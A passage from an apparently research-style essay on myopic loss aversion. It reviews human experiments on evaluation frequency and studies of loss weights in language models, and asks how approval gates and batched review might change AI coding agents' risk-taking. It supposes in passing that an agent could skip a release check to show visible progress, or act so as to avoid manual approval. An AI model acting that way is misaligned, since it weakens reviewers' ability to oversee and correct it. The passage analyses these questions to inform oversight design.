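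A larger replication found a much smaller effect. In *Myopia in Investment Decisions*, Trillos, Brière and colleagues gave the original nine-round bet to more than 4,500 active investors. Those who chose and evaluated frequently invested only about 3.5 percentage points less than those who did so less often. Trillos and colleagues also examined records of over 732,000 employees at French firms and found a nearly identical reduction when portfolios came up for evaluation more often.

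The next table compares the gaps in experiments that used the original bet:

| Experiment | People compared | Gap between infrequent and frequent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Haigh and List, traders only | 54 | About 30 points |
| Gneezy and Potters | Just over 80 | About 17 points |
| Schwaiger and colleagues, original version | 350 | 11.6 points |
| Trillos and colleagues | Over 4,500 | About 3.5 points |

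The gap is smaller in studies with larger samples. We would expect this if small experiments were published mainly when they happened to find a large gap, but the participants also differed between studies. Schwaiger and Hueber found no significant effect among online workers overall but did find one among the more attentive workers, so an experiment with distracted participants may underestimate the effect.

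In *Myopic Loss Aversion and Investment Decisions*, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested retail traders in the laboratory and compared the results with two years of their stock market transactions. The laboratory results only partly predicted how they traded.

### Is loss aversion the cause?

People could take less risk under frequent evaluation for reasons other than loss aversion. In *Reevaluating Evidence on Myopic Loss Aversion*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010) examined individual participants' behavior instead of group averages.

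Their objection follows from the formula. If someone stakes x in one round of the original bet and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains, the bet is worth

⅓ × 2.5x − ⅔ × λx = x × (0.83 − 0.67λ)

A loss-averse person should bet everything if the part in brackets is positive, because a larger stake is then always better, and nothing if it is negative. This holds even if each extra unit of money matters less than the last, as in prospect theory, because that shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. But many participants staked an amount in between.

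This is a good objection to the formula, but the difference between the groups remains. Even if people hedge because they aren't sure what they want, or because staking half feels like a sensible compromise, they may still stake less when they have to face each round separately.

Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues raised a more basic problem when they estimated how heavily participants in such experiments weighed losses and found little loss aversion. If they are right, the evaluation schedule changes how people group their choices, but economists have misidentified why that grouping affects risk-taking.

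Some of the evidence that losses matter comes from Thaler and colleagues, whose participants took more risk once losses disappeared. In *Psychological and environmental determinants of myopic loss aversion*, Hopfensitz and Wranik (2008) tested 114 students and didn't find a general effect of frequent evaluation. The effect was particularly likely when the first rounds brought losses, and among people with little confidence in their own decisions. I'd treat these details as suggestive, because dividing the students among three schedules and then again by luck and personality leaves small groups.

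There is better evidence that grouping matters. Benartzi and Thaler showed workers either one-year returns or returns over a longer horizon, and asked how they would invest their retirement savings. The workers who saw the long-run returns chose to invest more in shares. Neither group received feedback between decisions, so only the grouping of the returns differed. *Myopic loss aversion: Potential causes of replication failures* (Klos, 2013) found that the usual effect became much weaker after participants had estimated their total return from all the rounds. Asking people to think about the total seems to have some of the same effect as evaluating their results less often.

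### Seeing results or making choices?

The group that bets every three rounds differs from the other group in two ways. It gets results less often, and it chooses less often. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Myopic loss aversion*, separated the two by adding a third group to the nine-round bet. This group fixed its stake for three rounds, like the infrequent group, but watched each round play out and wrote down each result separately. In all, 135 students took part, and staked these shares of their money:

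| Rounds | Choose every round, see every round | Choose every three, see every round | Choose every three, see every three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 56.6% | 50.9% | 63.9% |
| 4–6 | 60.6% | 62.8% | 72.7% |
| 7–9 | 61.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| All | 59.5% | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Over the whole experiment, the new group behaved almost exactly like people who chose every round. Bellemare and colleagues concluded that feedback alone produces the effect.

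This is less clear in the individual blocks. By the last three rounds, the new group had moved closer to the people who saw results every three rounds. Feedback then accounted for 6 points of the gap and choosing for about 9, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The reported tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. Bellemare and colleagues appear to have counted every round as a separate observation, even when a student made one choice for three rounds, judging by the averages and spreads. In the first block, this gives a p-value of 0.001 for the effect of feedback, whereas counting each student once would give about 0.05.

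In that first block, the students in the second and third columns chose their stakes for rounds one to three before they had seen any results. If the 13-point gap between them isn't chance, it came from knowing how they *would* see the results. Beshears and colleagues noticed the same early difference in several of these experiments, and inferred that people anticipate how unpleasant frequent results will be. But in the experiments by Thaler and Larson, where people didn't know the odds, the effect took time to develop. An AI agent told its review schedule in its instructions might likewise react from the first step, while an agent that hasn't been told would have to learn the schedule as it goes.

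Langer and Weber's *Does commitment or feedback influence myopic loss aversion?* (2008) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Bellemare and colleagues. It found that how long people had to commit to a choice had a substantial effect, that feedback had a much smaller one, and that the two interacted strongly. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Langer and Weber's participants carried winnings over from one period to the next. Fellner and Sutter's *Causes, Consequences, and Cures of Myopic Loss Aversion* (2009) also varied commitment and feedback separately, and found that people invested more when they had to commit for longer.

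The largest studies so far support Langer and Weber. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, ran two studies with much greater statistical power than earlier ones, and varied feedback and decision frequency independently in each. They attribute the effect mainly to how often people can revise their investments.

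This fits their earlier stress test, in which students who chose every three rounds invested more even though they saw each round's result listed separately and could have judged the rounds one by one. It also fits the Pittsburgh lottery experiment, where decision frequency affected risk-taking without any feedback, although there people took more risk when they decided more often.

The field experiment by Larson and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that decision frequency explains the difference in risk-taking. Both groups of traders could trade at any moment, and only the prices they saw differed, yet the groups invested differently.

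One possible explanation is that people don't make a decision every time they are allowed to. Traders who received infrequent prices saw about 14 different prices over the two weeks, while the others saw about 1,555. Each new price gives a trader a reason to consider selling. A trader who has seen nothing new for three hours has little reason to reconsider, so more feedback may have led to more decisions. This would reconcile the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

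I think the newer studies deserve more weight than Bellemare and colleagues', because they are much larger and were designed to answer this question. But feedback probably still matters when it prompts people to reconsider.

People don't seem to choose the schedule that would make them invest more. In *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes*, Charness and Gneezy (2010) let participants pay to make investment choices more often. Many paid, although people who could choose more often invested less in an asset that gained on average. Someone who deploys an AI agent may similarly like being able to step in at every action, whether or not this improves the agent's choices.

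### Progress reports and approval gates

The distinction matters for agents because some kinds of review change only how often an agent gets feedback, while others also change how often it can choose what to do. Suppose the coding agent has committed to a five-step plan. If a reviewer comments on each step as it finishes but the agent has to complete the plan anyway, only the frequency of feedback changes. An approval gate before each step also lets the agent choose again before continuing.

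An experiment would need to separate four arrangements:

| | Agent chooses before every step | Agent commits to five steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict on every step** | Approval gate at each step | Fixed plan with a progress report after each step |
| **Verdict every five steps** | Free choice with batched review | Fixed plan with one review at the end |

The classic experiments compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right, so they change both factors at once. Likewise, if an agent took fewer risks with per-step approval than with a fixed plan, we couldn't tell whether the verdicts or the extra choices made it more cautious. If the newer results carry over to agents, moving from the left column to the right would make an agent more willing to take risks like the nine-round bet, while moving from the top row to the bottom would change little.

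However, an agent in an ordinary loop already chooses at every step, so an approval gate doesn't always add a choice. It adds one mainly when the agent would otherwise have put several actions into one script, or when the reviewer refuses an action and the agent has to find another. Going from a gate at every step to a review every five steps might therefore barely change the number of choices. Even if developers see no difference between those two schedules, a binding five-step plan could still make a difference.

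The agent also sees its tool results however often it is reviewed. To reproduce the infrequent group's conditions, an experimenter would have to hold back the tool results as well as the verdicts. That is possible when the agent is making a series of bets, but it would make it hard for the agent to fix a bug.

The participants in all these experiments were also looking at their own gains and losses, whereas an agent under review has its actions judged by someone else. People may respond differently to that kind of judgement.

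## Does it matter that someone else is doing the evaluating?

An investor who makes a bad bet loses their own money, while a manager who loses the company's money usually keeps their salary. But the manager may have to explain the loss to a boss who decides on their next bonus or promotion. They may then be careful or reckless because they fear blame or want to look competent, which has little to do with how they feel about losses and isn't the same as deciding well. The boss may also reward something other than what they want, such as progress that is visible by the next review.

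### Blame for single decisions

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique, which leads to two opposite errors. They are too cautious because they overlook how risks partly cancel out over many decisions, and too optimistic because they forecast from their own plans and neglect how similar plans have turned out. The remedies are to treat each decision as one of a series and to start forecasts from the record of similar cases, an approach called the outside view.

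Koller, Lovallo and Williams argue that companies build narrow bracketing into their procedures when they judge projects in isolation. Many companies also hold one person responsible for the outcome of a single uncertain project, without separating what that person controlled from bad luck. A large company can absorb a few failures, but a person whose only project failed has no other results to offset it.

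Suppose a manager can take on ten projects, each a larger version of Samuelson's bet, with an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000. The manager should expect to explain five failures if the boss judges each project separately, but has only a 17% chance of having to explain a loss if the boss judges the total. Now suppose blame for a loss hurts the manager three times as much as praise for a gain pleases them. The manager will then turn down every project if the boss judges them separately, but accept all ten if the boss judges the total. This can happen even if the manager isn't loss-averse about money, because blame that outweighs praise has the same effect.

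Blame can also make a manager more cautious when the boss evaluates less often. In the earlier example, skipping the release check usually saves 15 minutes but occasionally loses 100. A single skipped check loses time, and so leads to blame, 10% of the time, while ten skipped checks lose time overall 26% of the time. If the same manager has to adopt one policy for ten releases, they will skip the checks when the boss judges each release separately and run them when the boss judges all ten together.

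### Other people's money

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2010), in *Myopic Investment Management*, had people make the nine-round bet with a client's money. People still took less risk when they evaluated the results more often, and they took less risk with the client's money than with their own. As in the original bet, the people who saw results more often also chose more often.

The effect of frequency seems to weaken when people act for someone else. *Risk-taking on behalf of others*, a review by Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020), reports that the 2010 experiment found less myopic loss aversion with clients' money, and that several other studies found people to be less loss-averse when deciding for others. If so, loss aversion should matter less for managers than for private investors, and managers' incentives should matter more.

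It is less clear whether people are generally more careful with other people's money. Eriksen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 128 papers that found people take slightly more risk for others. Their own experiment, in which 190 people did three different tasks, found a weak tendency to take less risk for others. Only 3% of participants took more risk for the other person in all three tasks or less risk in all three.

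### A contest between investors

Competition might even reverse the effect of frequency. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave the nine-round bet to 280 students. Of these, 160 kept whatever they earned. The other 120 competed in groups of three, in which the student with the most money after nine rounds won 600 Norwegian kroner and the other two got only a small fee for taking part. The students staked these average amounts out of 100:

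| | Choose and see results every round | Choose and see results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own earnings | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| Compete for one prize | 59.9 | 54.7 |

Students who kept their earnings showed the usual pattern, while competitors took more risk when they made choices and saw results every round. The gap between the two groups of competitors was about 9 points over the first six rounds but 5 over all nine, with a p-value of 0.087. Even that p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treats each student's decisions as if they came from different people.

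In a regression that allows for this, the gap among competitors is significant only when each student's last decision is left out. That removes round nine for one group but rounds seven to nine for the other, and both groups of competitors staked the most in those rounds. The evidence that competition changed the effect of frequency is stronger than the evidence that it fully reversed it, because the change was significant with or without the last decisions.

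Eriksen and Kvaløy had worked out that short-sighted competitors should do the opposite. If all three bet nothing in a single round, they tie and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so nobody gains by betting. Over three rounds, anyone who bets while the others don't has a 70% chance of finishing ahead.

They suggest that competitors dislike falling behind. A high stake fixed for three rounds could leave someone far behind the leader, while a high stake in a single round would set them back less. But the frequent group also saw their rivals' results more often, so they had more chances to notice they were trailing. Students in that group who were behind staked 68 on average, and leaders staked 47. The wish to catch up can't explain the whole pattern if the gap between the groups already existed in round one, as the results weakly suggest.

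Running several AI agents on the same task and keeping only the best result creates a similar contest, because a bold attempt that fails is discarded just like a cautious one that comes second.

### Scientists with longer to prove themselves

In laboratory experiments, frequent evaluation costs people at most some of their winnings. Scientists who do badly in a review can lose their funding.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of successful American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, funded one group for five years at a time and usually renewed the funding at least once. The other group had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose typical grant lasted three years.

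After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that Hughes funding increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number that were among the most-cited 1%. Hughes scientists also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones, which suggests they took more risks. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, but this is weaker evidence of risk-taking. They published more papers overall, so the proportion that did this badly may have changed little.

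The length of the review cycle was only one of several differences:

- Hughes was lenient at the first review. It ended 15.5% of appointments then, compared with 28.3% at the second review, and a scientist's output predicted only the second decision.
- A scientist who lost Hughes funding received two more years of support, whereas NIH money stopped.
- Hughes funded people, who could change direction freely, while the NIH funded specific projects.
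- Hughes scientists got more detailed feedback, including at annual meetings with other Hughes scientists.
- Hughes appointments brought more money and prestige. Per dollar, the Hughes scientists published no more papers than those with NIH grants.

Hughes also selected its scientists and may have spotted people who were about to try something new, so the study can't show what a longer review cycle would do by itself. It does show that frequent feedback can accompany infrequent decisions, since Hughes scientists heard criticism of their work every year but Hughes decided only every five years whether to keep funding them.

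For about three years after their appointment, Hughes scientists published at much the same rate as the others, and they pulled ahead only after four or five. Strict reviewers in the third year might have concluded that the longer funding made no difference.

### Companies that had to report more often

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) found a similar problem in company accounts. Between 1950 and 1970, American regulators and stock exchanges pushed companies from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly financial reports. Companies had to switch at different times, so the researchers could match 545 that were forced to report more often with similar ones that already reported quarterly.

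After the change, the companies' annual investment in buildings and equipment fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the comparison group, and the drop lasted at least five years. This is a large drop, since the average company in the wider sample spent 8.6% of its assets a year on such investment.

The explanation is that investors can't easily tell a good long-term project from a bad one by its early results. A new factory costs money immediately and may take years to pay off, so investors who see several quarters of poor results may mark down the share price. A manager who cares about the price in the meantime has a reason not to build the factory. In the theory, this happens even though investors expect managers to underinvest and value the company accordingly, because a manager who invested properly would still look worse than expected.

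More frequent reports also give outsiders more information, which can make it cheaper for a company to raise money. They may reduce investment by stopping managers from wasting money, but Kraft and colleagues think this was not the main reason investment fell. Sales growth and productivity also fell after the change, and the drop in investment came mainly from industries where investment takes longer to pay off.

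The content of the reports seems to matter too. When Britain introduced a lighter form of quarterly reporting, 94% of the companies that had to adopt it gave no quarterly sales and earnings figures. A study using similar methods found no fall in investment. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, found that frequent reports made managers modestly more short-sighted.

An agent can be short-sighted without being cautious. If the coding agent investigates a failed release check, it may have nothing to show at the next review, whereas skipping the check lets it finish the release straight away. If reviewers reward visible progress, reviewing more often could therefore make the agent less cautious.

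### Watching actions instead of results

A supervisor can learn what someone did, how it turned out, or both. Prat (2005) argued in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that seeing results helps the supervisor but seeing actions can backfire.

His example is abstract, but it fits a security analyst who must say whether a program has a flaw. Half of all programs are flawed. Half of all analysts are good, but neither they nor their boss know which ones. A good analyst always recognises a flawed program but can only guess about a sound one, while a bad analyst guesses every time. Analysts care only about how likely their boss thinks they are to be good.

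Suppose the boss expects analysts to report honestly, and sees both the report and whether the program really had a flaw. The boss would then put these probabilities on the analyst being good:

| | Program has a flaw | Program is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst reports a flaw | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Analyst reports no flaw | 0 | 1/2 |

Raising a false alarm doesn't hurt an analyst's reputation, because good and bad analysts do it equally often, but missing a flaw proves that the analyst is bad. Every analyst is therefore better off reporting a flaw, whatever they believe. The boss knows this and so learns nothing about the program or the analyst from the reports, which are right only half the time.

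Now suppose the boss learns only whether the report was right. A correct report raises the boss's estimate of the chance that the analyst is good to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a wrong report, but then the two figures, weighted by how often each occurs, wouldn't average to the original 1/2.) Analysts now do best by saying what they believe, and they are right five times out of eight.

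Here the pressure to appear competent makes analysts too cautious, because skilled analysts are better at finding flaws. If they were instead better at recognising sound programs, the same pressure would lead analysts to approve everything. The pressure pushes analysts towards whatever people expect of a competent person, which could be caution or boldness.

The result holds only if the analyst knows something the boss doesn't and cares about the boss's opinion of their ability. The boss must also be unable to pay for correct reports, and one answer must be much better evidence of skill than the other. If good analysts also recognised sound programs at least three times out of four, analysts would still report honestly and the boss would gain by seeing the reports.

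The likelihood that the boss will learn the result also matters. An analyst who raises a false alarm to look clever takes a risk only if the boss will find out. Prat concludes that supervisors should avoid seeing an action before they can see its consequences. An approval gate instead shows the reviewer a command before it runs, and the reviewer may never check how it turned out. Someone with a reputation to protect would then have good reason to propose whatever the reviewer expects.

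Prat cites an earlier study in which American pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose clients mostly look at yearly returns. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

### Why check often, then?

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about someone's work never hurts the employer if the employer can base pay on it. Prat's result applies when the employer can't. When the employer can, as is often the case, frequent checks give workers less chance to neglect the job. Someone who knows that nobody will check their work for a year can put off the dull parts, or spend money on projects that only they care about.

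Frequent review also catches mistakes before more work depends on them. If a mistake is equally likely at any step and someone reviews the work every ten steps, an average of four and a half more steps follow the mistake before anyone looks. If someone must approve each step before the next begins, no further steps follow it, provided the reviewer notices the mistake. Azoulay and colleagues describe a theory in which timely feedback, combined with tolerance for early failure, encourages people to explore. The feedback helps because people waste less time on ideas that aren't working.

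It's harder to show that frequent checks prevent waste in practice. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, managers overinvested when they reported rarely, and more frequent reports didn't stop them. Having managers announce non-binding plans reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. An organisation might therefore get some of the benefit of close supervision by discussing a plan at the start and then leaving people to carry it out.

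### Which pressures need a career?

In Prat's model, the analyst conforms to protect a reputation. They gain when the boss thinks more highly of them, and the boss has only a few decisions from which to judge their ability. Someone who deploys an AI agent can test the agent's underlying model on thousands of tasks, so one decision reveals much less about its ability. The agent also has no next job to win. It might still have a small reputation to protect within a session, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks enough actions. This could influence the agent only if it knew about the rule and preferred to avoid manual approval.

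Managers who cut investment to protect the share price, and scientists who avoid risky projects before a grant renewal, also have careers that depend on the next review. An agent would need a similar incentive to act the same way, such as a reward for progress at each check or the risk that a user will end the run if nothing seems to be happening. In a contest, an agent can't try to catch up unless it knows how its rivals are doing.

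Fear of blame requires only that the decision-maker expects a penalty and prefers to avoid it, so it can arise without a career. An agent that keeps no memory between runs can't learn from one run to be careful in the next, though it can react to a refusal that is still in its context. Training can also change a model's behaviour without leaving it any memory of being penalised, so how reviewers score its work may matter even if it has no reputation.

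Oversight can correct an agent's mistakes whether or not the agent cares what anyone thinks. An approval gate stops a bad command, and a reviewer's comment can give the agent useful information.

An agent might also act as if it had a career. Language models learn from text by people who worry about blame, want to impress their bosses and dislike losses, and they may have picked up some of these habits.

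## Do language models weigh losses and group choices as people do?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they could have picked up both tendencies that make up myopic loss aversion: giving losses extra weight and judging each choice alone. Researchers have measured how dozens of models weigh losses, but they have hardly tested whether models judge each choice alone, which is the tendency a review schedule would affect.

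### Measuring a model's loss weight

Researchers usually measure a model's loss weight by offering it coin-toss bets and finding the smallest possible gain for which it accepts a given possible loss. If it accepts a bet that could lose $10 only when it could win at least $20, its loss weight is 2.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, fixed the gain at $6 and varied the loss. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its loss weight lies between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5, and they take the midpoint, 1.35.

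Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, varied both amounts and fitted a curve to the model's answers:

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G × G + β_L × L)

G is the gain, L is the size of the loss, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is equally likely to accept or refuse when the part in brackets is zero, which happens when

G = λL − β₀/β_G, where λ = −β_L/β_G

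Here λ, the loss weight, is the extra gain the model requires for each extra dollar of possible loss. The other term is a fixed amount it requires before it will risk anything. If that amount is large, the model is cautious even if its loss weight is 1.

The loss weight limits how much the evaluation period can matter. Take a coin toss that wins G or loses $100. Under the simple formula we used for Samuelson's bet, someone with a loss weight of λ accepts one toss if G is above 100λ. They accept two tosses judged together if

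¼ × 2G + ½ × (G − 100) − ¼ × 200λ > 0

which simplifies to G > 50 + 50λ. The table applies this to someone who doesn't weigh losses more heavily at all, and to the average loss weights from three reviews of experiments on people, which disagree widely:

| Loss weight | Gain needed to accept one toss | Gain needed per toss to accept two judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.07 | $107 | $103.50 |
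| 1.31 | $131 | $115.50 |
| 1.96 | $196 | $148 |

Grouping the tosses changes the decision for any gain between $148 and $196 if the loss weight is 1.96, but only between $103.50 and $107 if it is 1.07. The nine-round bet has a similar limit, since anyone with a weight below 1.25 stakes everything on either schedule. If language models have loss weights close to 1, myopic loss aversion could affect their choices only when a risk is barely worth taking.

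### Reasoning models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts appeared as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, chose much as someone maximising the average payoff would. The correlation with those payoff-maximising choices was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. Conversational models often changed their answers when the options swapped places or when gains became losses, and these changes affected them more than they affected people.

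Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that doesn't choose the option with the highest average isn't necessarily making the same mistake people make.

These results are only indirect evidence about loss aversion. Suppose you must choose between losing $50 for certain and a coin toss that loses either $100 or nothing. Doubling the weight of losses makes both options twice as bad, so it doesn't change which one you prefer. If a model answers differently when the same amounts are losses instead of gains, it is judging outcomes relative to some reference point, but that doesn't show how heavily it weighs a loss against a gain. Ge and colleagues note that choices between losses can't separate how heavily a model weighs losses from how consistently it picks the option it prefers.

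Tak and colleagues tested this more directly by offering coin-toss bets to Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They found little evidence of loss aversion. The model also valued gains almost in proportion to their size and weighted probabilities close to their stated values. The near-proportional valuation also undercuts the argument that frequent evaluation could make an agent bolder about rare disasters, because that argument requires each additional amount to matter less than the last. If larger models behave like this one, both versions of the theory fail for them.

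### Why did older models look more human?

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to contradict this. They asked twelve models sixteen classic questions, repeating each question 100 times per model. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and larger and newer models got more of these right. But on the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave fewer rational answers, and newer ones gave more human-like answers.

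Only one of the six preference questions measures loss aversion. The four most advanced large models split evenly on it, as their shares of human-like answers show:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Larger amounts matter less and less | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
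| Narrow framing | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Dislike of unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sixth question was about patience. The trend towards human-like preferences therefore combines several habits, some of them unrelated to losses.

The models differ too. Those that Bini and colleagues tested came out between 2022 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The answer template also put the choice before a short explanation, which left a model little room to work out the averages before answering. When a model labelled its reasoning as analytical instead of intuitive, its answer was about 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. That fits the idea that deliberation makes answers more rational, although the model attached the label after choosing.

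Ge and colleagues offer better evidence on this point, because they compared models from the same family. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning came much closer to maximising the average than the ordinary version did, and they saw the same pattern in two other families. They also found that larger models tended to be both more human-like and closer to maximising the average than smaller ones, so a trend towards human-like answers among older models doesn't rule out rational choices by newer ones.

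Differences between the kinds of model probably explain most of the conflict, and differences in the mix of questions explain some of the rest. Offering both kinds of model the same coin-toss bets with the same prompt would help separate these two explanations. For agents built on reasoning models, loss aversion currently looks like a weak reason to expect the review schedule to matter.

### The prompt can change the answer

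A model's loss weight also depends on the text it has just been given. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 one of the three reviews from the first table, then offered them bets. The more loss aversion the review reported in people, the more the models showed in their choices, even though the text presented loss aversion as a bias. Part of this effect may be instruction-following, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided.

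In another test, the researchers told the models that people preferred one of two invented currencies, although both had the same value. The models came to prefer it too, but less strongly when choosing it meant giving up more. This suggests that how much models copy people depends partly on what they lose by doing so.

Warning a model about human biases can make its answers less rational. Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, which made rational answers to the preference questions about 4 percentage points more common. They then added a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes. On the questions about prospect theory, this made rational answers about 29 percentage points less common than with the first instruction alone.

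Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent but also more sensitive to emotional prompts. When they prompted Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, to feel fear, it refused every coin toss, so they couldn't estimate a loss weight for it.

This can mislead anyone testing review schedules. Instructions that describe a check at every step may mention errors and danger more often than instructions that describe one check at the end. The wording might then make the agent cautious, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the caution to the schedule.

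### Do models judge choices one at a time?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models capable of distinguishing between single and repeated gambles*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they would take a bet, offering one play in some sessions and five in others. One bet had an even chance of winning ¥2,000 or losing ¥500. Eight others had different odds but the same average gain of ¥750. Across 3,587 usable answers, the models accepted 80% of single bets and 90% of repeated ones.

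Zhou and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.82, meaning that repetition raised the number of acceptances per refusal by 82%. Their regression allows the effect to differ between the two models, so this figure is for GPT-3.5 alone. The same regression implies a somewhat larger effect for GPT-4, though the difference could be due to chance:

| Model | Accepts one play | Accepts five plays | Odds ratio |
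|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 92% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 accepted the even bet every time, whether for one play or five, so the number of plays affected its choices only on the other bets. In an earlier experiment, 43% of people accepted the even bet for one play and 63% accepted it for five.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old, but Zhou and colleagues also offered the even bet to two models from 2025. Claude Opus 4 accepted it 86% of the time when it would be played once and 100% when it would be played five times, while Llama 4 Scout's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 84%. These newer models showed the same pattern, though they are no longer current either.

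It resembles the choice of Samuelson's colleague, who refused one toss but wanted a hundred. However, loss aversion doesn't explain it well. Weighted by probability, each of the nine bets has a gain of ¥1,000 and a loss of ¥250. Under the simple formula, a model should therefore refuse a single play only if its loss weight is above 4, which is about twice the highest average in the first table.

Another possible explanation is that the models were predicting what a person would do, since Zhou and colleagues prompted them to make decisions like a person. The researchers settled on this wording after simpler prompts produced refusals, one-sided answers or choices without reasons. If so, the results don't show how the models would choose without that instruction.

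The experiment also varied the number of plays, while a review schedule changes only how the same actions are grouped. Five plays of the even bet gain ¥3,750 on average and have a 3% chance of ending behind, compared with ¥750 and 50% for one play. A sensible agent might therefore prefer the five plays even if it doesn't bracket narrowly. A proper test would offer the same five bets one at a time in one condition and all together in the other.

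Bini and colleagues' question about narrow framing doesn't settle this either, because it involves no risks that could cancel out. It adapts a shopping problem in which people are more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. Most of the large models answered as people do, which shows that they judged the saving against a single purchase.

### The nine-round bet with DeepSeek

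The closest test of the whole theory is a master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Myopic Loss Aversion (MLA) Revisited* (Wang, 2025). Wang ran the nine-round bet with people and with agents based on DeepSeek's models. Both groups showed the usual effect, taking less risk when they received feedback more often.

Wang also had people make the bet with DeepSeek as a financial adviser, and the usual pattern no longer held. People who accepted its advice became more attached to their existing choices, while those who rejected it showed the opposite of myopic loss aversion.

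An agent that maximises the average would stake everything under both schedules, so Wang's agents can't have been doing that consistently. But Ge and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 came close to maximising the average while DeepSeek-Chat did not, so a result from one DeepSeek model may not hold for another.

Like the original experiment, the thesis changes feedback and decision frequency together, so it can't show which of the two affected the agents. Wang was testing whether DeepSeek could stand in for human participants, and nobody reviewed the agents' decisions. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. One thesis on one company's models is a reason to run a larger experiment, but a weak basis for choosing a review schedule.

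### Has the model seen this bet before?

Many papers describe both the nine-round bet and how people respond to it. A model trained on those papers could reproduce the human result from memory. It could also recognise a test of bias and calculate the average payoff to avoid appearing biased. Recognition could therefore make a model look more or less loss-averse than it is.

Some evidence suggests that models draw on the theory. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 explain its choices in their bets and used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into themes. One of the four themes for single plays was "loss aversion and psychological effects". The label is GPT-4o's, but it reads more like textbook psychology than a personal dislike of losing ¥500.

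However, memory can't explain all the results. The question about small probabilities in the study by Bini and colleagues comes from Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 paper on prospect theory, which is at least as famous as the nine-round bet, yet none of the four large models ever gave the human answer.

Researchers can make a model less likely to recognize a classic gamble by changing its details. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) goes further by presenting the same odds in different scenarios, and then as bare mathematics. It also points out that context affects people's choices, citing a study across seven European countries in which participants took fewer risks in health scenarios than in equivalent scenarios about bombs.

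An experimenter could change the odds of the nine-round bet and replace the lottery with a series of software releases. If the gap between schedules then disappeared, the original result probably came from recall. The new bet should be only slightly favourable on average, because a model with a loss weight near 1 would accept a very good bet on any schedule.

Zhou and colleagues treat each session as a separate participant, but their main result comes from thousands of sessions with just two models. Running more sessions would measure more precisely how those two models answer the questions, but not how other models would.

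### From stated odds to real tasks

In all of these experiments, the model reads a description of a gamble. An agent with a failed release check doesn't know that skipping the check has a 10% chance of wasting 100 minutes. It has to estimate both the probability and the loss, or at least notice that it is taking a risk.

In some trials, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Every model then moved further from maximising the average payoff, while people moved closer to it. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. A test with stated odds may therefore make a model look more rational than it would be if it had to learn the odds from experience. These trials were still easier than a real task, because the payoffs were neatly listed and the models didn't have to act to obtain them.

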